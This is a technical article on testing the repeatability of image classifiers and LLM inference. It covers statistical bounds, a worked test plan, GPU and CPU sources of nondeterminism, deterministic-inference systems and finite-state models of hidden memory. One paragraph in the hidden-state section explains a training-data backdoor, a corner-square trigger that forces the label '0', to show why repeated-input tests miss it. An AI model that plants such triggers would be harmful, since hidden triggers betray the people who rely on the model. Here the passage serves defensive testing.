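Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of a mismatch and that the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no mismatch in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this probability falls below 5%, a clean result would be surprising, so we can rule out such values of p with 95% confidence. The largest value that remains is the upper bound:

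p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 0.03% for 10,000 trials and 8.7% for 33. It takes 59 trials to get the bound below 5% and 299 to get it below 1%.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the "rule of three", which puts the bound at 3/n for samples larger than 30. It also warns that zero observed events don't prove that the event can't happen, and that readers should ask how thorough the method of detection was. This applies here too, because a test that compares only labels can miss changes in the scores. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the more flexible formula because it allows other levels of confidence. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and the bound for 33 trials rises to 13%.

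The formula assumes independent repeats, which are hard to get because all the repeats in one session amount to a single observation of anything fixed at start-up. For example, a program might choose at start-up between two routines that round differently, picking the rarer one in a fifth of its sessions. Because it uses the same routine for the whole session, 10,000 repeats in one session will always match. A tester who applied the formula would report a mismatch rate below 0.03%, even though a fifth of all start-ups give different scores.

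Fresh sessions solve this problem. If the reference session used the common routine, there is only about a 0.06% chance that none of 33 further sessions would use the other one. Schlögl and colleagues saw outputs vary between sessions on one GPU, which gave four different outputs over 33 sessions. Even fresh sessions may not be fully independent. If a program saves its choices to disk and reloads them, the testers have to delete the saved file before each restart. If they run every session overnight on an idle machine, they learn little about how the program behaves on a busy one.

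Likewise, running one image 10,000 times provides many observations of that image but still samples only one image. One image may be more informative than this suggests when outputs are compared bit by bit. Schlögl and colleagues ran twelve combinations of inputs and weights through one layer on a range of processors, and the processors fell into the same groups of matching outputs every time. But they tested only that layer and looked at whether outputs differed, so their result doesn't show that one image can stand for others when testing whether a label changes.

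Testers should count sessions for claims about start-ups and images for claims about images. Treating 60 sessions of 1,000 images as 60,000 trials gives a bound that is far too optimistic. The low-margin images don't belong in the count, because the testers selected them for being unusual.

By the same formula, bounding the mismatch rate at one in a million takes about three million trials without a mismatch, or nearly six years at one minute per trial. A team that needs a rate this low has to explain why the system can't produce a mismatch, for example because it uses only whole-number arithmetic, and use the test to check that explanation.

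### A worked plan

For example, a small classifier sorts machine parts into ten classes. It uses 32-bit floating point and runs on a board with a GPU. Up to four cameras feed it, so the batch size varies from 1 to 4 in service.

The team draws 1,000 images at random from its test set. From a separate pool it takes the 200 images with the smallest margins, which will include ties for first place if there are any. A reference session presents all 1,200 images one at a time and stores the scores. The team then collects these outputs for comparison:

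| What the team varies | Sessions | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each image ten more times in the reference session | 1 | 12,000 |
| Fresh sessions on an idle board | 59 | 70,800 |
| Fresh sessions with other programs loading the processor from start-up | 59 | 70,800 |
| Batches of 2, 3 and 4, with each image in every position and three sets of companions | 1 | 32,400 |
| A second board of the same model | 10 | 12,000 |

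The team chose 59 sessions because 59 clean sessions bring the bound just under 5%. The ten sessions on the second board give a much weaker bound of 26% and are enough to catch only frequent differences. The team starts the batch session by running each image alone, so it can compare the batches with a baseline from the same session.

The plan needs 130 sessions and 198,000 outputs. If each session takes 30 seconds to start and each image takes 10 milliseconds, the run will finish in under two hours. Each output is ten 32-bit scores, or 40 bytes, so all the outputs fit in about 8 megabytes and can be saved in full rather than only as hashes.

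The team writes down three criteria in advance:

- For a pass at bit level, every output must match its baseline in every bit.
- For a pass at label level, every output must have the same label as its baseline.
- For either pass to count, the classifier must reach its expected accuracy on the 1,000 random images, since a useless network can be perfectly repeatable. Kasa and colleagues excluded classifiers that barely beat guessing for this reason.

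Suppose all the repeats in the reference session match, and so do all the outputs from the second board. But the scores for every image differ from the reference in 3 of the 59 idle sessions and 11 of the 59 loaded ones, and the batches of 4 also differ from their baseline. The largest difference in any score is 0.00002, and no label changes. The classifier therefore passes at label level but fails at bit level.

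If the team had stopped after the first row of the table, it would have reported 12,000 matches and no failures. The full results suggest that the software makes a choice at start-up, that load affects that choice, and that a batch of 4 uses a different routine from smaller batches. The team can look for the start-up choice in the logs.

The pass at label level is fairly strong. Score differences of up to 0.00002 can change a label only if the leading score is ahead by 0.00004 or less, so if the smallest lead among the 1,200 images is 0.0003, no label came close to changing. Since no label changed for the 1,000 random images, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of similar images would change label in the same set of runs. It can also say that fewer than 5% of start-ups on an idle board would change the label of any image in the set.

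A system with two channels and a voter that compares their labels could use this classifier as it is, despite its bit-level failure. If the voter compares bits, the channels could disagree on every image from start-up until someone restarts one of them. In that case, the team would have to remove the cause and run the plan again from the beginning. It should also rerun the plan after any update to the driver or library.

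### When the requirement is a tolerance

If the test allows scores to differ by up to ε, outputs with matching hashes pass without further checking. Where the hashes differ, the team subtracts each score from its reference value and records the largest difference. The output passes if that difference is at most ε. In the worked example, a tolerance of 0.001 would turn the failure into a pass, since the largest difference is one-fiftieth of that limit.

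The same bound applies if a "mismatch" means a difference greater than ε. The team should also report the largest difference, because if it is just below ε, another session might exceed ε.

The random images become more important, because low-margin images are not necessarily the ones whose scores move furthest. Kasa and colleagues found that the largest shifts in their tests often affected texts the classifier had labelled with confidence. The team still needs the low-margin images to catch label changes. With a tolerance of 0.001, the label can change on any image whose top score leads by 0.002 or less, so the team should count these images and check their labels directly.

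Two channels can each be within a tolerance ε of the reference and still differ from each other by 2ε, if one scores ε above the reference and the other ε below it. The team must either set the voter to accept a difference of 2ε or set the limit for each channel at half of what the voter accepts.

The team also has to decide in advance what to do when a difference exceeds the limit. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes "kernel contracts" for the routines used in training and inference. Each contract specifies the acceptable differences and includes an escalation policy that assigns an action to each violation. For the parts classifier, the policy might require an investigation before the next release if a difference exceeds 0.001 but the label stays the same, and stop the release if any label changes.

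## Why the same input can give different outputs, and how to stop it

When the team in the worked plan tested its parts classifier, the scores changed after some restarts and in batches of 4. Such changes have a few known causes, and each produces a different pattern in the test results.

Schlögl and colleagues ran one of the widest searches for these causes in image classifiers. They kept the weights, input and software (TensorFlow 2.5.0) the same and changed only the hardware. Of their 75 platforms, 64 used a CPU and 11 used a GPU. The same network, given the same input, produced up to 26 different sets of final scores.

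Depending on the network, the CPU platforms gave between 3 and 16 different outputs, but each platform repeated its output every time. A repeated-input test would therefore have passed on all 64 CPU platforms, even though moving a network between them could change its scores. The GPU platforms gave between 8 and 10 different outputs, and no two GPUs shared an output. On the GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs also varied from run to run.

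Labels rarely changed for natural images. But Schlögl and colleagues point to their earlier work, in which they searched for artificial images that fall between the decision boundaries of two platforms. Those images got different labels on different hardware.

### Sums that finish in a varying order

A GPU can add up a long list by giving each core a share. If each core adds its result to a common total as soon as it finishes, using an operation called an atomic add, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. The hardware guarantees that every result is added to the total, but not in which order, so the rounding can differ from run to run.

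In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues measured how much such sums vary. On a CPU, they added the same list ten times and let the parallel threads combine their results in any order. They got five different totals, which differed from the sixteenth digit on. When they forced a fixed order, all ten totals matched. CPUs therefore don't guarantee repeatable results, and the ones in the TensorFlow study probably gave them because the software combined its partial sums in a fixed order.

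They then tested the operations that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, documents as non-deterministic. In 10,000 runs on an H100, a data-centre GPU, only a handful of these operations gave varying results. These included transposed convolution, which some image networks use to enlarge an image, and "index add", which adds values at positions given by a second list. The average relative difference never exceeded about five millionths.

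Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested the effect on a whole network, which sorts scientific publications into seven subjects from their contents and citations. Index add was the network's only source of variation. When they used repeatable training and the ordinary version of index add at inference, about 12% of the output values differed between runs, by a few millionths on average. No values differed when they used the repeatable version at inference instead.

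This is the one cause that even the simplest repeated-input test can catch, because the order in which the cores finish can change between two presentations in the same session. Large inputs give the cores more chances to finish in a different order, so a tester who shrinks the images to save time could miss it.

Combining the partial sums in a fixed order prevents this variation, and for plain sums it adds very little time. Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed 100 sums of about 4.2 million numbers each. The fastest repeatable method took 0.2% longer than the fastest non-repeatable one on an older Nvidia GPU and 4.5% longer on a newer one. On an AMD GPU, the fastest method was a repeatable one.

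Other operations slow down more when made repeatable. On the H100, the repeatable version of index add took 161 microseconds and the ordinary version took 13, while inference with the whole network took 3.9 milliseconds instead of 2.2. The documentation also wasn't fully reliable. When the researchers asked PyTorch for a repeatable version of a related operation, they got an error message.

They also ran the network on a Groq chip that follows a schedule fixed in advance, down to the clock cycle, so there is no race between cores. The run took 0.066 milliseconds. Two of the researchers worked for a Groq company, so an independent timing would be useful.

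A team that sets a tolerance for variation should be careful about estimating the largest likely difference from the typical one. Rounding differences don't always follow the bell curve that engineers often assume when they make this estimate. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found a bell curve for one method of summing on GPUs but not for another, and they couldn't explain the second shape because Nvidia doesn't publish how its scheduler works.

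*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He and colleagues, gives good reasons to doubt many engineers' view that racing sums cause nearly all variation on GPUs. Its short example program multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result is bitwise identical to the first, even though the GPU works in parallel and uses floating point. The post explains that a language model usually computes its output without any atomic adds, because programmers have found ways to avoid them with little loss of performance.

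The same probably holds for most image classifiers. Once Schlögl and colleagues controlled for the other causes they had found, every output was repeatable on every CPU and GPU they tested. They therefore ruled out races between cores in their experiments.

### Algorithms chosen by timing at start-up

The GPU variation in their study came from how the software chose its algorithms. A program can compute a convolution, which slides filters across the image, in several ways. It can rearrange the image so that the whole operation becomes one matrix multiplication. It can also use Winograd's method, which transforms the image and the filter to reduce the number of multiplications, or a Fourier transform, which turns the sliding into simple multiplication. These methods all give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but they round at different points.

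No algorithm is fastest for every layer, so just before the first inference, the software fills a buffer with random numbers, times each available algorithm once, and keeps the fastest for the rest of the session. Other traffic on the connection to the GPU, or a brief delay in memory, can change which algorithm runs fastest in the test. The software repeats the test for each convolution, so a network with 20 convolutions has 20 chances to end up with a different set of algorithms.

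An Nvidia P100 GPU gave four different outputs over 33 sessions. Schlögl and colleagues recorded six different sequences of algorithms behind them. Some early layers used one of three approaches, depending on the session.

A different sequence doesn't always change the output. Two versions of the matrix method differ only in whether they store the rearranged image or compute it as they go, so their results are identical. Another GPU, an RTX 2070, produced two sequences but only one output. The researchers also found that the same GPU could produce different sequences, and a different number of outputs, in another host computer. A team testing a second unit should therefore test a second complete system, not just a second graphics card.

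Because the software makes this choice at start-up, differences appear only between fresh sessions. Software for language models has the same weakness. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, repeated an automatic search for the fastest settings on the same GPU and got a different result for one of nine matrix shapes. When two candidates are almost equally fast, measurement noise determines which is chosen. Across three GPU models, the search chose the same settings for only three of the nine shapes.

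Engineers can remove this cause by not choosing algorithms based on timing measurements. TensorFlow has a setting that makes it use the first available algorithm instead of the fastest, which should give the same choice in every session. The setting doesn't guarantee the same choice on two different GPUs, because they may support different algorithms. Alternatively, engineers can run the search once during development, store the fastest algorithms it finds, and ship those choices with the network. The inference program should then stop with an error if a stored choice is missing, because silently running a new search would let the choice vary again.

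### Instruction sets and core counts

Different CPUs in the study gave different outputs even though they didn't run timing comparisons, mostly because of vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once. When adding a list of numbers, a program keeps eight running totals if the instruction handles eight numbers, or sixteen if it handles sixteen, and combines them at the end. This changes how the numbers are grouped, which can change the last digits of the sum. Some CPUs can also multiply and add in a single step that rounds once instead of twice.

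Schlögl and colleagues ran one network on all the two-core machines available from Google's cloud service and found five groups with matching outputs. They then compared these groups with 169 features that the processors reported. The groups lined up with support for different vector instructions:

| Processor families | Vector support that sets the group apart | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Sandy Bridge, Ivy Bridge | None of the features below | 1 |
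| Intel Haswell, Broadwell | 256-bit vectors | 2 |
| Intel Skylake, Cascade Lake | Some 512-bit vectors | 3 |
| Intel Ice Lake | Further 512-bit features | 4 |
| AMD Rome, Milan | AMD's own vector features | 5 |

This is a correlation, and many features always occur together, so the researchers couldn't attribute the change to a single one. For the AMD chips, they suspect that broader design differences may matter more than the vector instructions.

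The number of groups also depended on the number of cores, falling from five to four with 4 or 8 cores and to three with 16 or more. When more cores share the work, each core's part can become too small to fill the widest vectors, so newer processors use the same narrower instructions as older ones. An engineer who rents a larger machine of the same type may therefore get different scores.

In a test, these differences appear only when the processor or the number of cores changes.

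Using the same processor model with the same number of cores removes the differences in output, while changing the number format only reduces them. On one set of CPU platforms, Schlögl and colleagues counted nine different outputs with the usual 32-bit numbers, three with 16-bit numbers and four with 64-bit numbers. The 16-bit format rounds away many small differences, and the 64-bit format keeps more digits before rounding. But when the platforms were grouped by their 16-bit output, the groups looked almost arbitrary, with AMD Rome processors appearing in all three depending on their core count.

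Matching final scores also don't prove that two platforms did the same calculation, because later layers can erase earlier differences. Many networks, for example, replace every negative value with zero after a layer, so two different negative values both become zero. When the researchers compared all 60 layers of one network, the number of differing results mostly grew from layer to layer but sometimes fell. Two platforms that agree on one image only because a difference was erased may disagree on another.

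### Routines that depend on the batch size

A GPU routine can be repeatable and still give an image different scores in different batches. Suppose a GPU has four cores and must add 1,000 products for each image. With four images in the batch, each core can compute the whole sum for one image. With only one image, three cores would be idle, so a fast routine splits the sum into four parts of 250 and then adds the subtotals. This changes the order of addition, which can change the score. Small batches can also lead the software to use different multiplication instructions, each with its own order of addition.

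Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason language-model services give varying answers even when nothing in the settings is random. A busy server groups whatever requests have arrived, so its batch size depends on traffic. The server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user who repeats one request has no control over the others and so sees the answer change.

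To measure the effect, He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open language model, set to always pick the highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word). They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

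For a classifier, the point where the answers split is more informative than the 80 answers themselves, because choosing a token is a kind of classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible label. The model chose the same first 102 tokens in all 1,000 runs. At the next token, two options had nearly equal scores, and 0.8% of the runs chose differently from the rest. A classifier makes only one such choice per image, but its label can still change between runs if the top two scores are nearly equal.

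When He and colleagues switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The hardest step to change was attention, in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Its sums can be so long that the GPU has to split them, so they fixed the size of the pieces and let the number of pieces vary. For example, a sum of 1,000 terms always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is.

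The fix made inference slower. On one GPU, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard routines, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention routine. The post attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimized software. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown for matrix multiplication, where the batch-invariant routine had a peak speed 63% below that of Nvidia's own routine. On complete workloads in SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, the deterministic mode handled 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second.

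For classifiers, it is easier to keep the batch size constant. Gond and colleagues point out that most GPU routines add numbers in the same order for every batch of the same shape. The parts classifier serves up to four cameras, so it could always run a batch of 4 and fill any empty places with blank images. This would waste some computation when fewer than four cameras send an image, but the engineers wouldn't have to write any new routines.

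This works only if an image's position in the batch doesn't affect its output either. Position does matter in stream-k, a method described by Thinking Machines Lab, because it splits the sums differently for different parts of the output. A similar routine might explain why Kasa and colleagues saw scores shift when they moved a text within a batch. If the hardware is fast enough, running every image alone avoids the problem.

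### Cheaper and verified determinism

Companies that serve language models can't easily keep the batch size constant, so researchers have looked for other ways to get repeatable outputs. Their solutions differ in their guarantees and assumptions.

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, generates text with the fast standard routines and checks it afterwards. The check works as follows:

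1. The system generates a few dozen tokens in whatever batch the traffic produces.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a batch of fixed size, adding dummy tokens if there are too few.
3. If the two versions match, it releases the tokens to the user.
4. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next one from the recomputed version, and continues from there.

The system also replaces the intermediate results stored during the fast pass with those from the check. Otherwise, small differences could remain in memory and affect later tokens.

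LLM-42 guarantees the same text for the same request, whatever the load. This depends on the routines in its check adding numbers in the same order for every batch of the same shape, regardless of an input's place in the batch. The guarantee doesn't extend to other GPU models. The main advantage of LLM-42 is that it requires extra work only for requests that need repeatable text. In one test with 11 simultaneous requests, the server produced 931 tokens per second without any guarantee. When one request needed repeatable output, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 produced 911.

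Cooper and colleagues designed ReproFuse to produce identical outputs on different GPUs. It fixes the order of addition for each shape of matrix and uses only standard 32-bit operations. It avoids the GPU's specialized matrix units because they differ between generations and Nvidia doesn't document their internal rounding. The guarantee therefore rests on one assumption, that every GPU carries out the 32-bit operations exactly as the international floating-point standard prescribes.

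In seven test cases, ReproFuse produced bitwise identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Nvidia's own 32-bit routines did not produce identical results across all three generations in any of the cases.

The guarantee covers only the layers that multiply by a weight matrix, which account for most of the computation in a language model. Attention still uses ordinary routines. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, only one problem produced different text on different GPUs with ReproFuse, and Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention step in the first layer. Without any fix, between 31% and 100% of the problems produced different text. ReproFuse is also 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that reduces rounding errors without fixing the order of addition.

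The comparison with LayerCast suggests that greater precision alone can't guarantee repeatable labels from a classifier unless engineers can rule out near-ties. Cooper and colleagues found that, when the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens is small, the number of near-ties falls in proportion to the gap. Reducing rounding differences to a tenth should therefore reduce the number of changed tokens to about a tenth, but not to zero. Image classifiers may have a different share of near-ties, but the same limit applies to them.

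The same experiments produced a false alarm that any tester could run into. One model's standard prompt included the current date, so test runs on different GPUs that started on different days used slightly different inputs. Up to 37.6% of the problems came out differently for that reason alone. The difference disappeared when the researchers used the same date in every run.

Both systems make individual routines repeatable, but this doesn't guarantee that the whole program is repeatable. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to address this by defining repeatability for a whole inference program. On a fixed configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random choices must get bitwise identical scores at every position both reach. This must hold regardless of which other requests are running, how the program divides up a long prompt, or whether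 it reuses stored results.

They then tested two popular programs, vLLM and SGLang, in the modes that are supposed to provide this. Each mode can use either FlashAttention 3 or Triton for its attention routines. The table shows how many pairs of outputs were bitwise identical. "Batch" covers changes in the batch, and "All" also includes changes in how the program divided the prompt, generated the text and reused stored results.

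| Program and attention routines | Llama 3.1 8B: batch (of 296) | Llama 3.1 8B: all (of 784) | Gemma 3 4B: batch (of 296) | Gemma 3 4B: all (of 784) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 784 | 193 | 209 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 296 | 784 | 242 | 447 |
| SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 784 | 206 | 291 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 296 | 402 | 256 | 338 |
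| Vosti | 296 | 784 | 296 | 784 |

Three of the four production set-ups gave identical outputs in every test on the Llama model, but none of the four did so on Gemma. Some of Gemma's attention layers look only at nearby tokens, and whether FlashAttention 3 uses a special routine for these layers depends on the longest text in the batch. One long request can therefore change the arithmetic for all the others. Qin and colleagues say the mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, since the "deterministic" modes may never have been meant to cover these cases. A team that uses such a mode still has to test it with its own network.

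Vosti, the inference program they wrote to meet their definition, comes with a mathematical proof in two parts. The first shows that scheduling and stored results never change the numbers that go into each GPU routine. The second compares two runs of each routine, such as one with a full batch and one with a single input. An automatic checker proves that both runs apply the same operations in the same order to the input they share, so the results must match in every bit. This avoids having to analyse the size of the rounding errors.

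The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, that the checker translates the routines faithfully, and that the attention step never produces an infinite or invalid number. It applies to one fixed combination of hardware, compiler and number format, and it doesn't show that the outputs are correct. It is also long, at about 65,000 lines for a 14,000-line program. In the tests, Vosti generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes.

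### Why a binary network on a fixed circuit should pass

Doran and Reif's inference hardware avoids all four causes. Each neuron in LFC's fully binary layers works by counting and receives at most 1,024 values, so its count fits in 11 bits and the circuit never has to round it.

Without rounding, the order of addition can't change the sum. Swapping neighbouring numbers and regrouping them can turn any order into any other. In floating point, swapping is harmless because a + b always equals b + a for ordinary numbers, but regrouping can change the sum, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). With whole numbers, both steps are exact.

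The exception is overflow. Some hardware holds an overflowing total at its maximum, which makes the order of addition matter again. With a maximum of 127, for example, 100 + 50 − 60 gives 67 if the circuit adds 100 and 50 first, because it cuts 150 down to 127. If it computes 50 − 60 first, it gets the correct answer of 90. LFC's counts can't overflow as long as the circuit reserves 11 bits for them. For a network with larger whole numbers, the designers have to check the largest possible total of every neuron.

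The fixed circuit removes the remaining causes because it doesn't time competing algorithms at start-up, choose between vector instructions, or use separate routines for large and small batches. CNV, whose scores Doran and Reif compared, also adds whole numbers.

If the inference ran on the PYNQ board, the 10,000 matching outputs are expected from the design. The test could still have failed because of a flipped bit, a circuit clocked too fast for its wiring, or a mistake in the software that sends images to the board and reads the results. Passing is mainly evidence against such faults.

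The result should carry over to binary networks on some other hardware, because it depends more on the use of whole numbers than on the type of chip. The usual 32-bit floating-point format stores every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so a GPU that uses it to add up 1,024 values of +1 or −1 also makes no rounding errors, in any order. But bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, stores every whole number exactly only up to 256, so a running total kept in it could round. A convolution that uses a Fourier transform would also round, because it multiplies the whole numbers by sines and cosines.

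It doesn't carry over to a network with fractional weights on a GPU, where the software has to round nearly every sum and each of the four causes can change the rounding. Even the P100 would probably have given 10,000 matching outputs within one session. So the test can give the same result for a circuit whose outputs cannot vary as for a GPU whose outputs can change after a restart.

Engineers who want the same assurance on ordinary hardware as the circuit gives can convert their network to whole numbers, as in the Raspberry Pi experiment. Schlögl and colleagues cite earlier work in which this removed all differences between platforms. They then have to show that the converted network is still accurate enough. Engineers who keep floating point have to use the same algorithms, batch size and platform every time.

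## What a passed test shows about hidden internal state

Even with perfectly repeatable arithmetic, a classifier can label the same image "7" in the morning and "1" in the afternoon if the program has retained information from the images it processed in between. Doran and Reif acknowledged in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* that their test doesn't rule out "internal states". That phrase has at least three meanings, and how much a passed test shows depends on which one is meant.

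### Three meanings of "internal state"

Hidden internal state can mean memory, which is anything the program keeps from one image that could change its output for a later one. For example, a running count of the images is memory if some output depends on the count.

Hidden internal state can also mean the activations, the outputs of the hidden-layer neurons while the network processes one image. LFC has 3,072 of them. Every network with hidden layers has activations, so no test could show that they are absent. They are normally harmless because the program recomputes them for each image. A matching label doesn't show that the activations matched, since the 1,024 neurons in one LFC layer can form 2¹⁰²⁴ patterns and there are only ten labels.

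Finally, hidden internal state can mean learned behaviour that only certain inputs bring out. Suppose someone adds digits with a small white square in one corner to the training data and labels them all "0". The trained network may read ordinary digits correctly but label any digit with the square "0". Security researchers call this a backdoor, and the square is its trigger. The network has no memory, because its weights are frozen and each image always gets the same scores. A tester who presents an ordinary 7 ten thousand times will get "7" every time, and will get "0" every time after adding the square, so the network passes the repeated-input test in both cases.

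The repeated-input test therefore checks only for memory. A more thorough memory test wouldn't help find a backdoor, because a backdoor can work without memory. To find one, testers have to try different images or examine the training data and the weights.

### Memory as a state machine

Computer scientists model a program with memory as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a limited number of states. When it is in state s and receives input x, two rules determine what happens:

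next state: s′ = d(s, x)

output: y = o(s, x)

*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gives the example of a program that reads text one character at a time and prints only the comments. A comment ends with an asterisk followed by a slash, so the effect of a slash depends on the character before it. Chow's design needs four states to keep track of what it has read.

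An image classifier takes an image x and returns y, which is either a set of scores or a label. The classifier is stateless in effect if y depends only on x in every state it can reach. It may still have memory that never affects its output, such as a log file.

In the repeated-input test, the classifier starts in state s₀ and receives the same image x 10,000 times. It moves to s₁ = d(s₀, x), then to s₂ = d(s₁, x), and so on, reaching s₉₉₉₉ for the last presentation. A pass means that the outputs o(s₀, x), o(s₁, x), …, o(s₉₉₉₉, x) were all equal. The test doesn't reach states that only other images produce, or show how the states it does reach would affect the outputs for other images.

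If the machine has at most 10,000 states, a pass proves that its output for x would stay the same however long the repetition continued. By the first presentation after the test at the latest, the machine must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats the same loop. The test has therefore covered every state that repeating x can reach. Thirteen bits of memory allow only 8,192 states, which is within the limit, but fourteen bits allow 16,384, enough for a counter that runs past the end of the test.

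### Three machines that pass

Each machine in this table reads digits perfectly except in one situation. All three pass when a tester restarts them and shows them a picture of a 7 ten thousand times.

| Machine | How the state changes | How the state affects the output | Sequence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late counter | Every image adds 1 to a 16-bit counter that starts at 0 | At the counter's maximum, any image gets the wrong label | Any image, 65,536 times |
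| Flag set by the 4 | A 4 sets a flag | If the flag is set, a 7 gets the label "1" | 7, 4, 7 |
| Flag set by the 7 | A 7 sets a flag | If the flag is set, a 4 gets the label "9" | 4, 7, 4 |

The late counter's fault is an example of what Peleska (2008), in *A Formal Introduction to Model-Based Testing*, calls the "time-bomb problem", where a system works properly for an unknown number of rounds and then fails when some hidden condition arises, such as a counter overflow. If the counter is small, testers can catch the fault by running the test for longer. Doran and Reif's CNV W1A1 took 328 microseconds to classify an image on the PYNQ board, so 10,000 presentations take about 3.3 seconds and 65,536 take about 21 seconds. But it would take 16 days to reach the maximum of a 32-bit counter and about 190 million years to reach that of a 64-bit one.

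The two machines with flags have the same design with the digits swapped. If the tester repeats both the 4 and the 7 and restarts the machine in between, both machines pass both tests. They can also pass without the restart. For example, if the 7s come first on the machine where a 7 sets the flag, all 10,000 of the 4s that follow get the label "9", so their labels still match one another.

Repeating more images separately doesn't solve the problem. Repeating each of the 10,000 MNIST test images 10,000 times would take 100 million presentations, or about nine hours on the board. With the same number of presentations, a tester could show every image directly after every other one. Comparing the outputs from that sequence with outputs from a fresh start would expose both flags.

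### How many sequences a proof would take

The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no experiment can fully identify a machine from its inputs and outputs, because some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment. For example, if the longest sequence in a test has L images, a classifier with a counter could label L images correctly after every restart and get the next one wrong. No finite test can rule this out if the testers know nothing about the classifier's memory.

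They can do better if they know that the machine has at most m states and can reset it to its initial state. Chow proved that a finite set of sequences is then enough to check a machine against its specification. His proof assumes a specification with at least two states, but the argument for a stateless classifier is short:

1. Suppose the classifier isn't stateless in effect. Then it can reach some state s in which some image x gets a different output from the one it gets straight after a reset.
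2. The shortest route from the initial state to s never passes through the same state twice, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter. With m states, the route therefore takes at most m − 1 images.
3. Presenting x at the end of this route produces the different output, after at most m images in total.
4. If the testers try every sequence of m images and reset the machine before each one, at least one of their sequences will begin this way and expose the memory.

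Shorter sequences wouldn't be enough, because a counter with m states can delay its effect until image number m.

With k different images, there are kᵐ sequences to try. The table shows how long this would take for the 10,000 test images at 328 microseconds each, excluding resets.

| Number of states | Sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one bit of memory) | 10⁸ | 18 hours |
| 3 | 10¹² | 31 years |
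| 4 (two bits) | 10¹⁶ | 416,000 years |
| 256 (one byte) | 10¹⁰²⁴ | about 10¹⁰¹⁵ years |

If each reset took 30 seconds, even the test for one bit would take 95 years. These tests would also cover only the test set. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images, far too many to present even once each.

Chow tried his method by hand on much smaller problems. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 sequences, with an average length of three inputs. He considered it crucial to keep the numbers of states and inputs small. Peleska notes that a machine's finite memory always limits its number of states, but that this limit is far too large to be useful in practice. A single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

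### Where classifiers keep memory

Testers who know where a classifier could keep memory can look for it directly, which takes far fewer sequences.

Recurrent networks have memory by design. They store some numbers after each input and feed them back in with the next one, which helps them follow speech or video. Suppose a network stores a value h, which starts at 0 and becomes 0.9h + 0.1x after each input x. If x is always 1, h goes from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.271 and gradually approaches 1, so the network's scores drift at first and then settle. The repeated-input test can detect this drift, but not if the tester discards the early outputs as a warm-up or compares only labels.

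Batch normalization can also carry memory if engineers leave it in training mode, because it then updates running averages for later use in evaluation mode. By default in PyTorch, each batch moves a running average a tenth of the way towards that batch's own average. Ten presentations of one image move it 65% of the way, and 44 move it 99%. The test outputs can all match, because in training mode they don't depend on the running averages. But if the program later switches to evaluation mode, it will rescale every image with averages taken from a single picture. An ordinary programming mistake could therefore cause the same fault as the flag set by the 7. The finished networks on Doran and Reif's board don't have this problem, because their thresholds are fixed.

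A pseudo-random number generator has memory because each draw moves it to the next number in its sequence. Hydari and Iqbal write a language model's output as a function of the token probabilities and the generator's state, so the output is always the same when both are the same. In a classifier, dropout left on by mistake would usually cause a mismatch within a few repeats. A program that uses random numbers only to break ties is harder to catch, because an image without a tie never triggers a draw.

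Programs that serve language models often cache the intermediate results for the start of a text and reuse them when another text starts the same way. Qin and colleagues compared each prompt's scores from an empty cache with its scores after another request had filled the cache. In vLLM's default mode, only 3 of 14 pairs were bitwise identical on each of two models. In its batch-invariant mode, one or three pairs still differed on Gemma 3 4B, depending on the attention routines.

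A cache of finished answers would make the repeated-input test almost meaningless. If the program recognizes a repeated image and looks up its earlier answer, the network runs once and the other 9,999 outputs are copies. Testers may notice that the repeats come back much faster than the first output. They should switch off the cache for this test and check separately that the cache returns the right answers.

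Some systems keep learning while in use, for example to adapt to new lighting, so their weights are part of their internal state. Repeating an image might raise the score of its top label slightly each time without changing the label. The system would then pass a test that compares only labels, even as it drifted from the version the engineers tested. A hash of the stored weights file wouldn't reveal the drift if the program changes only the copy in working memory.

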